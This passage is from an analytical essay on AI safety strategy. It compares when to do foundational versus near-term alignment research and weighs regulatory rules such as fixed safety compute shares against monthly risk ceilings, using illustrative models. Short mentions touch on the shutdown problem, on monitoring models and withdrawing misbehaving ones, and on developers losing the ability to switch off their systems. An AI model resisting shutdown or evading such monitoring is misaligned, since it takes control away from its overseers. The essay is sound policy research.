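| Growth | Labour spent early on recruiting or fundraising can produce much more labour later | Usually against, since recruiting competes with research |
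| Serial depth | Some work consists of stages that must follow one another | For |

Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later because of nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what will be useful. The earlier research might address the wrong risk, duplicate what others would do anyway, or take far more effort than it would with better tools. Labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. Surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he advised spending the next decade mainly on growth, skills and direction, and doing more direct research in the decades after.

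That decade is now over, so the same considerations support more direct research than they did then, though they don't determine which kind. MIRI tried to avoid nearsightedness by choosing problems common to nearly all advanced AI, but this works only if its researchers identified those problems correctly. Near-term researchers can observe the systems they study, so nearsightedness affects them less if the dangerous systems are the same or closely related.

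Ord allows for some early research, to find out whether a risk is credible or to win the academic respect that attracts more people. One reply to his essay goes further, arguing that doing research attracts researchers and teaches them things that planning can't, whereas a movement that only discusses research draws people who like discussing it. The reply adds that the movement may collapse before its later, more productive phase begins. When the EA Forum revived the essay in January 2026, one commenter argued that the past decade should have had more community growth at the expense of research, because the community still has too little talent and power for the problems it faces.

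### Research that takes a fixed number of years

Ord was least certain about serial depth. Based on examples from business, he thought work might need to start at most a couple of years early. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, thinks the lead time for alignment could be much longer.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer would be fatal because the long pieces would not be finished in time, even if the project completed all 900 person-years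 of the divisible research.

He criticises the common defence that a piece of research advances alignment more than it advances capability. That comparison treats a year of one kind of research as interchangeable with a year of another. On his view, S is not a single quantity, because part of the requirement is a number of calendar years, which a capability pause provides but extra staff do not.

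Soares thinks many people can fairly easily share the work of observing how current models behave, but not the work of developing the right concepts. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on subtly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in them but young enough to start again, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many talented people join at the end.

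Critics reply that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas wartime programmes have sped up engineering enormously. A defender answers that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it at once. Another critic points out that Soares's conclusion may not hold if a less rigorous "craft" of alignment is good enough over some range of capability. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that even when work can be divided, extra researchers help only if they take on different useful tasks, because two teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one.

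Soares's 25-year figure is invented, and nobody has measured how much alignment work has to be done serially. The argument requires only that one essential part of the work take longer than the time available. But it supports starting early only if there is still enough time to finish. If three years remain, a 25-year sequence started today can't be finished in time unless there is a pause or AI completes the remaining stages much faster. Without either, the labour would do more good elsewhere. MIRI's shift from theory to campaigning for a halt makes sense on these assumptions.

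### When near-term research stops being ahead

Leaving serial depth aside makes the effect of the requirement curve easier to see. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a published source.

Suppose a unit of near-term research gives three units of protection against the dangers of today's models, while a unit of foundational research gives one. Suppose also that near-term research loses half its value with each unit of capability gained, while foundational research keeps its value. Once capability has risen by x units, a unit of near-term research gives 3 · 2^(−x) units of protection. This equals 1 when x = log₂ 3, so near-term research protects more until capability has risen by about 1.6 units.

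If a fixed requirement of 12 units comes due once capability has risen by one unit, meeting it takes either 8 units of near-term research done now or 12 of foundational research. If it comes due once capability has risen by three units, meeting it takes 32 units of near-term research or the same 12 of foundational research.

A fixed requirement continues to apply as capability rises. In the first case, researchers would have to replace near-term knowledge as it fades, which takes about 2.8 more units of near-term research for each unit of capability. Their total passes 12 units when capability has risen by about 2.4. Reaching safety therefore takes less work with near-term research in this case, but maintaining it soon takes more.

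In the next table, research continues as capability grows, adding one unit for each unit of capability gained. The last column shows the convex requirement from the original worked example, 0.1C², with capability starting at zero.

| Capability C | Stock, near-term research only | Stock, foundational research only | Convex requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
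| 4 | 4.1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 10 | 10 |

The near-term stock levels off at about 4.3 units, where old knowledge fades as fast as new knowledge arrives. If the requirement is a fixed 3 units from C = 2 onward, near-term research meets it immediately and for as long as the work continues, while foundational research falls short until C = 3. With the convex requirement, near-term research falls short from about C = 6.5 and foundational research only after C = 10. Any requirement that rises without limit eventually passes 4.3 units, so near-term research at this pace will eventually fall short of it.

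The curve produces this reversal only because the two kinds of research lose value at different rates. If both kept all their value, or both lost half of it, near-term research would give three times as much protection as foundational research at every level, and the shape of the requirement wouldn't matter.

Near-term research also contributes more when researchers do it shortly before they need it. The stock at C = 10 is largest if they do foundational work until C is about 8.4 and near-term work from then on. This yields 11.3 units, compared with 10 from foundational research alone.

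In the example, the choice between foundational and near-term research depends on how much capability will rise, although people usually discuss it in terms of how many years remain. Somebody who expects superintelligence in three years has good reason to prefer near-term research if they think it is only slightly beyond current models. If they instead expect AI to improve enormously in that time, they should expect near-term methods to lose as much of their usefulness as they would if the same improvement took thirty years. Separately, foundational research may still be too slow to help.

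The break-even point would also come later if near-term researchers chose methods that keep working as capability grows. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* recommends reasoning in detail about how alignment techniques will scale to AGI, rather than mainly solving early versions of the problems in existing systems. If this let near-term research keep 80 percent of its value with each added unit of capability, instead of half, it would stay ahead for about 4.9 units instead of 1.6.

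### If nobody can foresee the later problems

The example assumes that foundational research keeps all its value, but a steeply rising requirement may give us reason to doubt that. A requirement can be convex because familiar problems get harder, for instance when a given fault does more damage in a stronger system. Early theory about such a fault would then become more useful with time. But the requirement can also be convex because each level of capability brings new kinds of problem, and researchers can't develop a theory of those problems if nobody can describe them yet.

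Soares and Fallenstein tell the story of Poe to show the value of a good concept, but it also supports the case against doing foundational research now. They call Poe's essay on chess machines remarkably sophisticated in many ways, yet he wrote it more than a century before Shannon supplied the concepts he lacked. Further work along Poe's lines might have contributed nothing to computer chess, and researchers who now theorise about superintelligence may be in a similar position.

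We can include this by letting foundational research lose value too. Near-term research still starts three times as productive and loses half its value per unit of capability.

| Value foundational research keeps per unit of capability | Foundational research pulls ahead after |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.6 units |
| 80 percent | 2.3 units |
| 60 percent | 6.0 units |
| 50 percent or less | Never |

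In the third row, foundational research becomes more valuable than near-term research only after losing about 95 percent of its own value, so neither kind of early research offers much protection against strong systems. People who expect this should use near-term methods for the models they have, and prepare for later ones by training researchers and building organisations that can respond to whatever appears. Ord makes a similar point about money, influence and supporters, which people can redirect once they know which final steps matter most.

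This preparation achieves more the longer it has to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At 20 percent, the available labour grows about sixfold in ten years but only 1.7-fold in three. If labour spent on recruiting multiplies at that rate, choosing early research over recruiting is justified only if early research is worth about six times as much as later research when ten years remain, or about 1.7 times as much when three remain.

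*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives an extreme version of the advice to build capacity. It models a fixed but unknown amount of safety research that people must finish before AGI arrives. In the comments, the author adapts the model from money to labour, assuming that the world has about 1 percent of the labour capacity it needs, that capacity-building earns a 20 percent return, and that the median date for AGI is 2050. The model then recommends doing no direct research before 2050 and spending about 30 percent of each decade's labour on it afterwards. This in effect gives up on the half of cases in which AGI arrives before 2050 in order to do better in the rest. The author calls the original a toy model and isn't sure that the labour version treats researchers' long careers correctly.

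In practice, doing research overlaps with building capacity. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at short timelines also trains a community that can move to other problems if AI takes longer. It adds that people can't always postpone long-term work without losing something. A researcher who spends five years on the failures of current models may be well placed to recognise a new kind of failure, even if every method they used has become obsolete.

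### Adding to the stock or lowering the curve

So far, research has added to the safety stock without changing the requirement. It might also reduce the requirement, for example by showing how to build systems that are easier to understand or correct at every level of capability.

Under the earlier convex requirement of 0.1C², with a stock that grows one for one with capability, the shortfall starts at C = 10. Five extra units of stock move that point to about C = 13.7, as the five-year pause did in the original example. A discovery that halves the requirement to 0.05C² moves it to C = 20. The discovery saves 5 units of safety work at C = 10, 20 units at C = 20 and 45 units at C = 30. With a fixed requirement of 10 units, the same halving would save 5 units at every level of capability.

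At any single level of capability, lowering the requirement by 5 units has the same effect as adding 5 units to the stock of safety work. As capability rises, however, the protection from near-term research shrinks, the protection from lasting knowledge stays constant, and the reduction in required work from lowering a convex curve grows. Someone who believes the curve is convex should therefore value foundational research very highly if they think it can lower the curve, but will see it as one more slow addition to the stock if they think nobody can.

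Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about this belief. The UK AISI hopes that an effective theory of training would provide "levers that scale with compute", which would become more useful as models grew. Soares and Fallenstein think people might build superintelligence from poorly understood heuristics, but probably could not align it afterwards. On that view, the requirement for such systems is practically impossible to meet, and the most valuable research is research that makes a different kind of system possible. To use Cotton-Barratt's examples, they hope that at least part of alignment will resemble error-correcting codes more than computer security.

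One critic of Soares's note on serial research doubts that mathematical work will achieve much beyond toy problems. A defender answers that the research mostly tries to establish how alignment could work at all, which may involve proving theorems about simpler questions, and that hardly any of it tries to prove that a particular system is aligned. The record so far partly supports the critic. In 2014, MIRI had only a partial answer to the shutdown problem, itself a toy problem. It began a separate research push in 2017 and said in 2020 that the push had largely failed. These failures are fair evidence that lowering the curve is slow, but too few people have tried for the failures to be good evidence that it is impossible.

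A successful theory could still fail to help. In the discussion of *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, one commenter thinks good methods for supervising advanced AI are reasonably likely to go unused because they are too hard to engineer. The theory might also speed up capability research. Soares and Fallenstein concede that progress on their agenda could make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, though they expect it to help much more with aligned ones. If the discovery in the example halved the requirement but also doubled the pace of capability progress, the stock would be only C/2 at each level. The shortfall would again begin at C = 10, which the world would reach in five years instead of ten.

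### Dividing researchers between the two

Diminishing returns are a reason to do both kinds of research. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the protection from each kind grows with the square root of the labour put into it, so four times as many people achieve twice as much. Use the original rates of fading and assume that researchers do all the work now. If the requirement must be met after capability has risen by one unit, the best division puts about 69 percent of the labour into near-term research and gives 20 percent more protection than near-term research alone. If it must be met after three units, the best division puts about 12 percent into near-term research and gives 7 percent more protection than foundational research alone. Because some labour goes to each kind, a wrong guess about the date does less damage than it would if everyone did the same kind of research.

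Uncertainty about which ideas will work is also a reason to try more than one. In a later agenda focused on machine learning, MIRI pursued several directions, partly in case some of the problems proved unsolvable in practice. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise covers a wide range of priorities, from testing systems and assessing the risk of losing control to specification, design and verification. Such breadth is sensible under uncertainty, but a funder can't use the list to decide how much to spend on each item.

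Researchers aren't interchangeable either. A gifted mathematician may contribute little to testing language models, and a good engineer little to decision theory. Forethought also distinguishes between people and money. It considers it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once should concentrate on short timelines, when talent is likely to be scarcer than funding, while funders have more influence if AI takes longer and there is time to build new projects.

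Splitting the labour can do harm if a project is worthless until it is complete. If two projects each need ten researcher-years and only ten are available, dividing those ten equally finishes neither project. This matters less for serial research, which needs many years but few people. In Soares's example, the part that takes 25 years occupies four of the forty researchers, so the other 36 can work on current models from the first day.

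## Fixed safety budgets and risk ceilings

Developers have to decide how much of their effort should go to safety, as well as how to divide researchers between kinds of safety work. A government that wants to set this amount by law has to do so before anyone knows how much safety work each level of capability requires. It can reserve a fixed share of resources for safety and accept the risk that remains, or it can cap the risk and allow however much delay is needed to stay under the cap.

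### Proposals of each kind

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that developers spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety research and at least 70 percent on serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research.

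The same document proposes a risk ceiling, under which a government could require each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk a month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. The figure comes from the example behind Gan's model, in which such a regime leaves about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach in 17 months. Since the early months are probably safer than the later ones, the AI Futures Project expects that the monthly cap would have to be higher than this 1 percent average.

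The group also concedes that a 1 percent risk per month is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks that staying below 1 percent might be extremely difficult. It considers a well-run ceiling the ideal rule, but recommends simpler rules first because a ceiling takes longer to prepare.

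### What a constant share achieves

Cotton-Barratt measures both axes by inputs, which makes a budget rule easy to draw. Suppose a developer spends 25 percent of its resources on safety and the rest on capability. It then spends a third as much on safety as on capability, so S = C/3. The requirements below are illustrative and use lower numbers than earlier examples.

If the requirement is a fixed 10 units from C = 8 onward, the developer falls short until C = 30 and overspends afterwards, with three times the safety work it needs at C = 90. If the requirement is 0.2C, the share is always sufficient, and 40 percent of the safety spending is surplus. If it is 0.01C², the share is sufficient until C is about 33. By C = 60, the developer has 20 units but needs 36.

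With the fixed requirement, the developer spends enough on safety but spends it too late, reaching the required 10 units only at C = 30. Had it put 56 percent of its resources into safety until C = 8 and nothing after that, it would have spent the same amount and never been short. With the convex requirement, any constant share eventually becomes too small. To keep meeting the requirement, the developer would have to put 40 percent of new spending into safety at C = 33, half at C = 50 and two thirds at C = 100.

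A safety percentage is also hard to interpret unless we know how the rest is used. In the next table, anything not used for safety or capability goes to customers or other uses.

| Share for safety | Share for capability | Safety stock | Fixed requirement met | Convex requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.25C | From C = 40 | Until C = 25 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.33C | From C = 30 | Until C = 33 |
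| 33% | 67% | 0.5C | From C = 20 | Until C = 50 |
| 33% | 33% | C | From C = 10 | Until C = 100 |
| 25% | 5% | 5C | Always | Until C = 500 |

The AI Futures Project's 25 percent belongs in the last row, because its minimum for customers leaves little for capability research. The second row also gives safety 25 percent, but the ratio of safety to capability spending is 15 times as high in the last row. The call for a third of research budgets may belong in the fourth row, since Bengio and colleagues describe the amount as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities.

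These ratios overstate the protection a budget provides. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability would, which halves the ratio in the last row to 2.5. Extra safety compute also has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 62 percent faster.

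### Peaks and steps

The safety tax, the ratio of safety to capability investment, can change as a technology develops. Cotton-Barratt describes its path by four features, which he lists in what he guesses is their order of importance for coordination.

How hard the safety requirement is to meet depends partly on the height of its peak. If developers never have to spend more than 0.1 percent on safety, they should manage fairly easily, but if they ever have to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability, they will need very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual increase, because after a large jump in capability, nearly all new work might have to go to safety for a while. The peak's duration also matters, since people may accept a heavy burden more readily if they expect it to be brief. The long-run level matters because competitors eventually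 have time to undercut anyone who keeps doing that much safety work.

He expects the amount of safety work required to peak at intermediate levels of capability, where developers have to do safety research as well as apply it. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, and a fully mature one has no important discoveries left, so developers only have to apply known safety methods. There could be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if safety researchers finished before capability researchers did. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

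Under the fixed requirement in the example, the required tax jumps from zero to a peak of 125 percent at C = 8 and then falls towards zero. A 25 percent share amounts to a constant tax of 33 percent, which is far too little at the peak and too much later. A constant share would have to be 56 percent to meet the requirement at the peak, and by C = 80 the developer would have 100 units of safety work where 10 were enough. Under a convex requirement, the required tax has no peak, and a constant share suits only a proportional requirement.

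A legislature could instead vary the share over time. In Gan's model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, within a limit on the services that customers lose. He finds that the regulator should take a larger share of customers' compute early, because early knowledge protects every later model and customers get more value from each unit of compute as models improve. With a limit of 11.5 percent of the services delivered during the 18-month climb, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without slowing capability. But starting early suits AI's peak only if the knowledge is still useful then.

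Capability thresholds are another way to vary the burden. Several leading developers have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability. Under such a policy, the requirement stays flat between thresholds and rises at each one. If the safety work actually needed follows a smooth, convex curve, the developer can fall further behind before each new threshold. Suppose the need is 0.01C² and a developer raises its safety work to match only at C = 20, 40 and 60. It does 4 units of work from C = 20, but needs nearly 16 just before C = 40, a shortfall of almost 12. Just before C = 60, the shortfall is almost 20. The developer could avoid the shortfall by doing enough work at each threshold to cover the need up to the next one, or keep it from growing by placing thresholds closer together as capability rises.

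### What a ceiling does on each curve

On Cotton-Barratt's graph of risk contours, a developer with a fixed safety budget follows a line of constant tax and crosses whichever contours it meets, while a developer with a risk ceiling follows one contour and accepts whatever tax that requires.

The next table continues the example with the total spending, on capability and safety together, that a developer needs to reach each level of capability. If the developer spends at a constant rate, the time needed is proportional to these totals.

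| Capability reached | 25 percent share, any curve | Ceiling, fixed requirement | Ceiling, requirement of 0.2C | Ceiling, requirement of 0.01C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 39 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| 120 | 160 | 130 | 144 | 264 |

With a fixed safety budget, the development timetable is the same on every curve. With a risk ceiling, development is faster than with the budget if the safety requirement turns out to be low, and much slower if it is convex. On the convex curve, the developer with a budget reaches C = 120 after spending 160 units, but has done only 40 of the 144 units of safety work it needs.

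A ceiling therefore requires less foresight than a budget, which has to be set by guessing the whole curve in advance. To enforce a ceiling, the regulator only has to know whether the present safety margin is positive. But nobody can say beforehand how long development under a ceiling will take, and a country with a close rival may not be willing to wait.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

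Gan examines whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay. In his scenario, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and the combined hazard from three companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each.

Both promises can hold only if each month of safety research provides enough protection. As the opening section explained, the final model needs about 4.05 units of safety knowledge to stay under the ceiling. A lab that puts all its compute into safety research learns 2.74 times as fast as usual. At the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, it would need 17.2 months to acquire those 4.05 units. It has 30 months, the 18 that development normally takes plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value, no rule can make both promises hold.

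That minimum is too generous, since a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore turns to a practical policy in which the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then repeats its original development path a year late. As in the earlier replay, repeating the path takes only an eighth of the lab's compute, and the rest still goes to safety research.

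Under this policy, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, it acquires 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months. Advancing at full speed doubles the hazard compared with only operating the final model, so the lab must halve the hazard one more time than the minimum calculation required. The total of 4.74 units is enough to do this. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months.

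Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69. Above 0.69, better evidence greatly reduces the loss from keeping the promises. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could let the lab study for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during development. The five-year loss would be 4.1 percent, and the risk would still be 8 percent if productivity equaled the fitted value.

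The gap between the two bounds is narrow only if knowledge stays useful. If half of it loses its value over the climb, the policy of learning first needs 1.07, while the minimum falls to 0.49 because Gan refits the scenario's hazards. A regulator who treated the fitted value as exact would then have no policy known to work. A longer delay would help in either case. Allowing three years instead of one would lower the main scenario's minimum from 0.57 to about 0.32. One country acting alone probably couldn't delay that long, but an international agreement might allow it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement that would delay superintelligence to 2040.

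If we measure safety work in months of research, uncertainty about productivity is uncertainty about the height of the requirement curve, because halving productivity doubles the months needed at every level of capability. Gan assumes the requirement stops at a fixed level, so he doesn't need to consider one that keeps rising ever faster. With a fixed requirement, once a lab meets the risk ceiling, it can keep to both the ceiling and its limit on delay from then on. But if the requirement along the original timetable eventually rises faster than the lab can learn, a constant limit on delay must eventually fail, however productive research is.

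### Comparing fixed shares with ceilings

Gan compares fixed compute shares with a risk ceiling by adjusting each until it delays development by a year. His compute shares are 7.7 percent for capability research, 25 percent for safety and the rest for customers. They lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 16 percent, while the ceiling lowers it only to 64.5 percent.

The ceiling does so badly because the lab develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling in month 13.1, and only then slows down and moves compute to safety. It spends nearly 17 months close to the highest permitted hazard, which alone adds about 0.83 to the cumulative hazard. The lab with fixed shares, by contrast, does extra safety research from the first day.

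At the fitted productivity, a lab that learns first, as in the previous calculation, meets the same ceiling and deadline with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The same rule can therefore permit a risk of 2 percent or 64.5 percent. A lab could even stay at the ceiling for all 30 months and incur a risk of about 77 percent without breaking the rule. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would limit total risk directly. It would also give a lab some reason to start safety research before it had to.

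He repeats the comparison for ten assumptions about safety research, seven of which appear below. The figures are reductions in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the rule makes catastrophe more likely. The middle column shows a rule that takes safety compute only from customers and causes no delay.

| Assumption about safety research | Fixed shares | Safety share taken from customers | Ceiling |
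|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 29.1 | 10.5 |
| A quarter as productive | 15.3 | 7.4 | −24.5 |
| Half of knowledge loses its value | 47.2 | 21.3 | −1.9 |
| A fifth of safety compute advances capability | 58.6 | 27.7 | −23.9 |
| Productivity triples as capability rises | 63.2 | 35.9 | 65.0 |
| Productivity grows with total compute | 70.9 | 43.7 | 73.7 |
| Final model stays dangerous after the climb | 64.3 | 32.9 | 52.3 |

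Fixed shares do better than the ceiling under eight of the ten assumptions. But if research produced no knowledge, they would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating dangerous models. Taking compute only from customers would leave the risk unchanged.

The AI Futures Project instead prefers a risk ceiling to a constant safety share, because it thinks a constant share adds most of its extra time at low capability, when the world needs it least. It would rather slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and AI can help with the research. The two assumptions under which Gan's ceiling does better are the closest to this view, because in both, safety research becomes more productive over time.

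The group also has a better kind of ceiling in mind, under which it expects companies to reduce their assessed risk by choosing safer designs, monitoring their models closely and withdrawing any they catch misbehaving. In Gan's comparison, a lab at the ceiling can only slow down and move compute. His table is therefore good evidence against a ceiling that companies respond to only in those two ways, but weaker evidence against one that changes how they build models.

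The result also depends on how Gan models a world with less productive research. He rescales the hazards so that full-speed development always carries a 75 percent risk. Without rescaling, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the original ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. With rescaling, the same ceiling raises risk by 6.6 points. Either way, development under the ceiling misses the deadline, with a delay of 25 months in one case and about 33 in the other.

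### Measuring the hazard

All of this assumes that someone can measure the hazard. In the AI Futures Project's proposal, the measure would be a weighted average of several assessors' judgments about a coming period. The assessors would have to judge the hazard in advance, because a single failure would be irreversible. The group notes that an existing assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimates of risk.

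Even the event whose risk is capped is hard to define. If it is defined as a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to intervene long before it happens. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but vaguer.

Experience would correct the risk estimates only slowly. A company that runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month has an 83 percent chance of getting through 18 months without one. At 3 percent a month, the chance is still 58 percent, so 18 months without a catastrophe does little to show which risk the company is running. For three companies, the combined risk over those 18 months would be about 42 percent at 1 percent a month each and about 80 percent at 3 percent. If assessors underestimated risk by a factor of three, every company could comply with the ceiling while the world ran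 about twice the intended risk.

Political pressure could add to such errors. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a firm it disliked. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety applies equally to every company, and violations of it are easier to prove.

Safety research is also hard to tell from capability research when companies must reserve a share of compute for safety. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the whole expense and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant. The group therefore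 suggests reserving about 5 percent of compute at first, so that little is lost if companies misuse all of it, and raising the share to 25 percent once the system works.

Auditors could then measure a budget fairly well, though it would show effort rather than protection. A government could also combine the two rules by requiring a minimum safety share from the start and adding a risk ceiling. Gan tests one fixed allocation that gives half of compute to safety and about 8 percent to capability. Under all ten assumptions, it keeps the hazard below 0.50 a month and meets the deadline. But that ceiling is ten times as high as the one in his main scenario, and customers lose up to 45 percent of two years' services.

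### Choosing a rule before anyone knows the curve

Decision-makers have to choose before the measurements are available. If they can estimate the probability that the curve is convex, they can work out how high that probability must be to justify a burdensome measure. The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation. They run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for safe development without delay, and already include the losses from waiting.

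| Rule | Score if the requirement levels off | Score if it is convex |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent share | 90 | 40 |
| Strict ceiling | 80 | 70 |

The ceiling loses 10 points if the requirement levels off and gains 30 if it is convex. Let q be the probability of the convex curve. The ceiling has the higher expected score if 30q > 10(1 − q), which means q > 25 percent. More generally, with a loss L on one curve and a gain G on the other, the break-even probability is

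q = L/(L + G).

A person can therefore think a fixed requirement is much more likely than a convex one and still prefer the risk ceiling, which is designed for the convex case. The ceiling is already the better choice when the probability of a convex requirement is 30 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how well the measure works. If poor risk estimates cut the gain from 30 points to 5, the break-even probability rises to 67 percent. If the curve is so steep that the world fails under either rule, or a rival without a ceiling takes over, the gain is zero and no amount of doubt about the fixed curve can justify the loss. Believing that the requirement is very steep can therefore weaken the case for a ceiling that only one country adopts.

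The break-even probability is lower if the decision can be reversed. If a regulator could see within a year or two that the requirement had levelled off, and then lifted the ceiling, the loss might be 3 points instead of 10, and the break-even probability would fall to 9 percent. The break-even probability also depends on ethical assumptions. Someone who counts the people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay, as Bostrom does, might put the loss at 20 points, which would raise it to 40 percent.

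People who can't agree on any probability could minimise regret instead. For each rule, they would calculate how far it falls short of the best rule on each curve, and pick the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here the share falls short by up to 30 points and the ceiling by up to 10, so they would pick the ceiling. The weakness of this method is that they would pick the ceiling even if the convex curve were extremely unlikely.

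Gan uses this criterion to choose among constant shares before anyone knows how safety research works. For the technologies he tests, committing early is only slightly worse than choosing the best constant share afterwards. The exception is safety research that also advances capability, because the regulator then doesn't know how much a given share will reduce services or how much delay it will cause.
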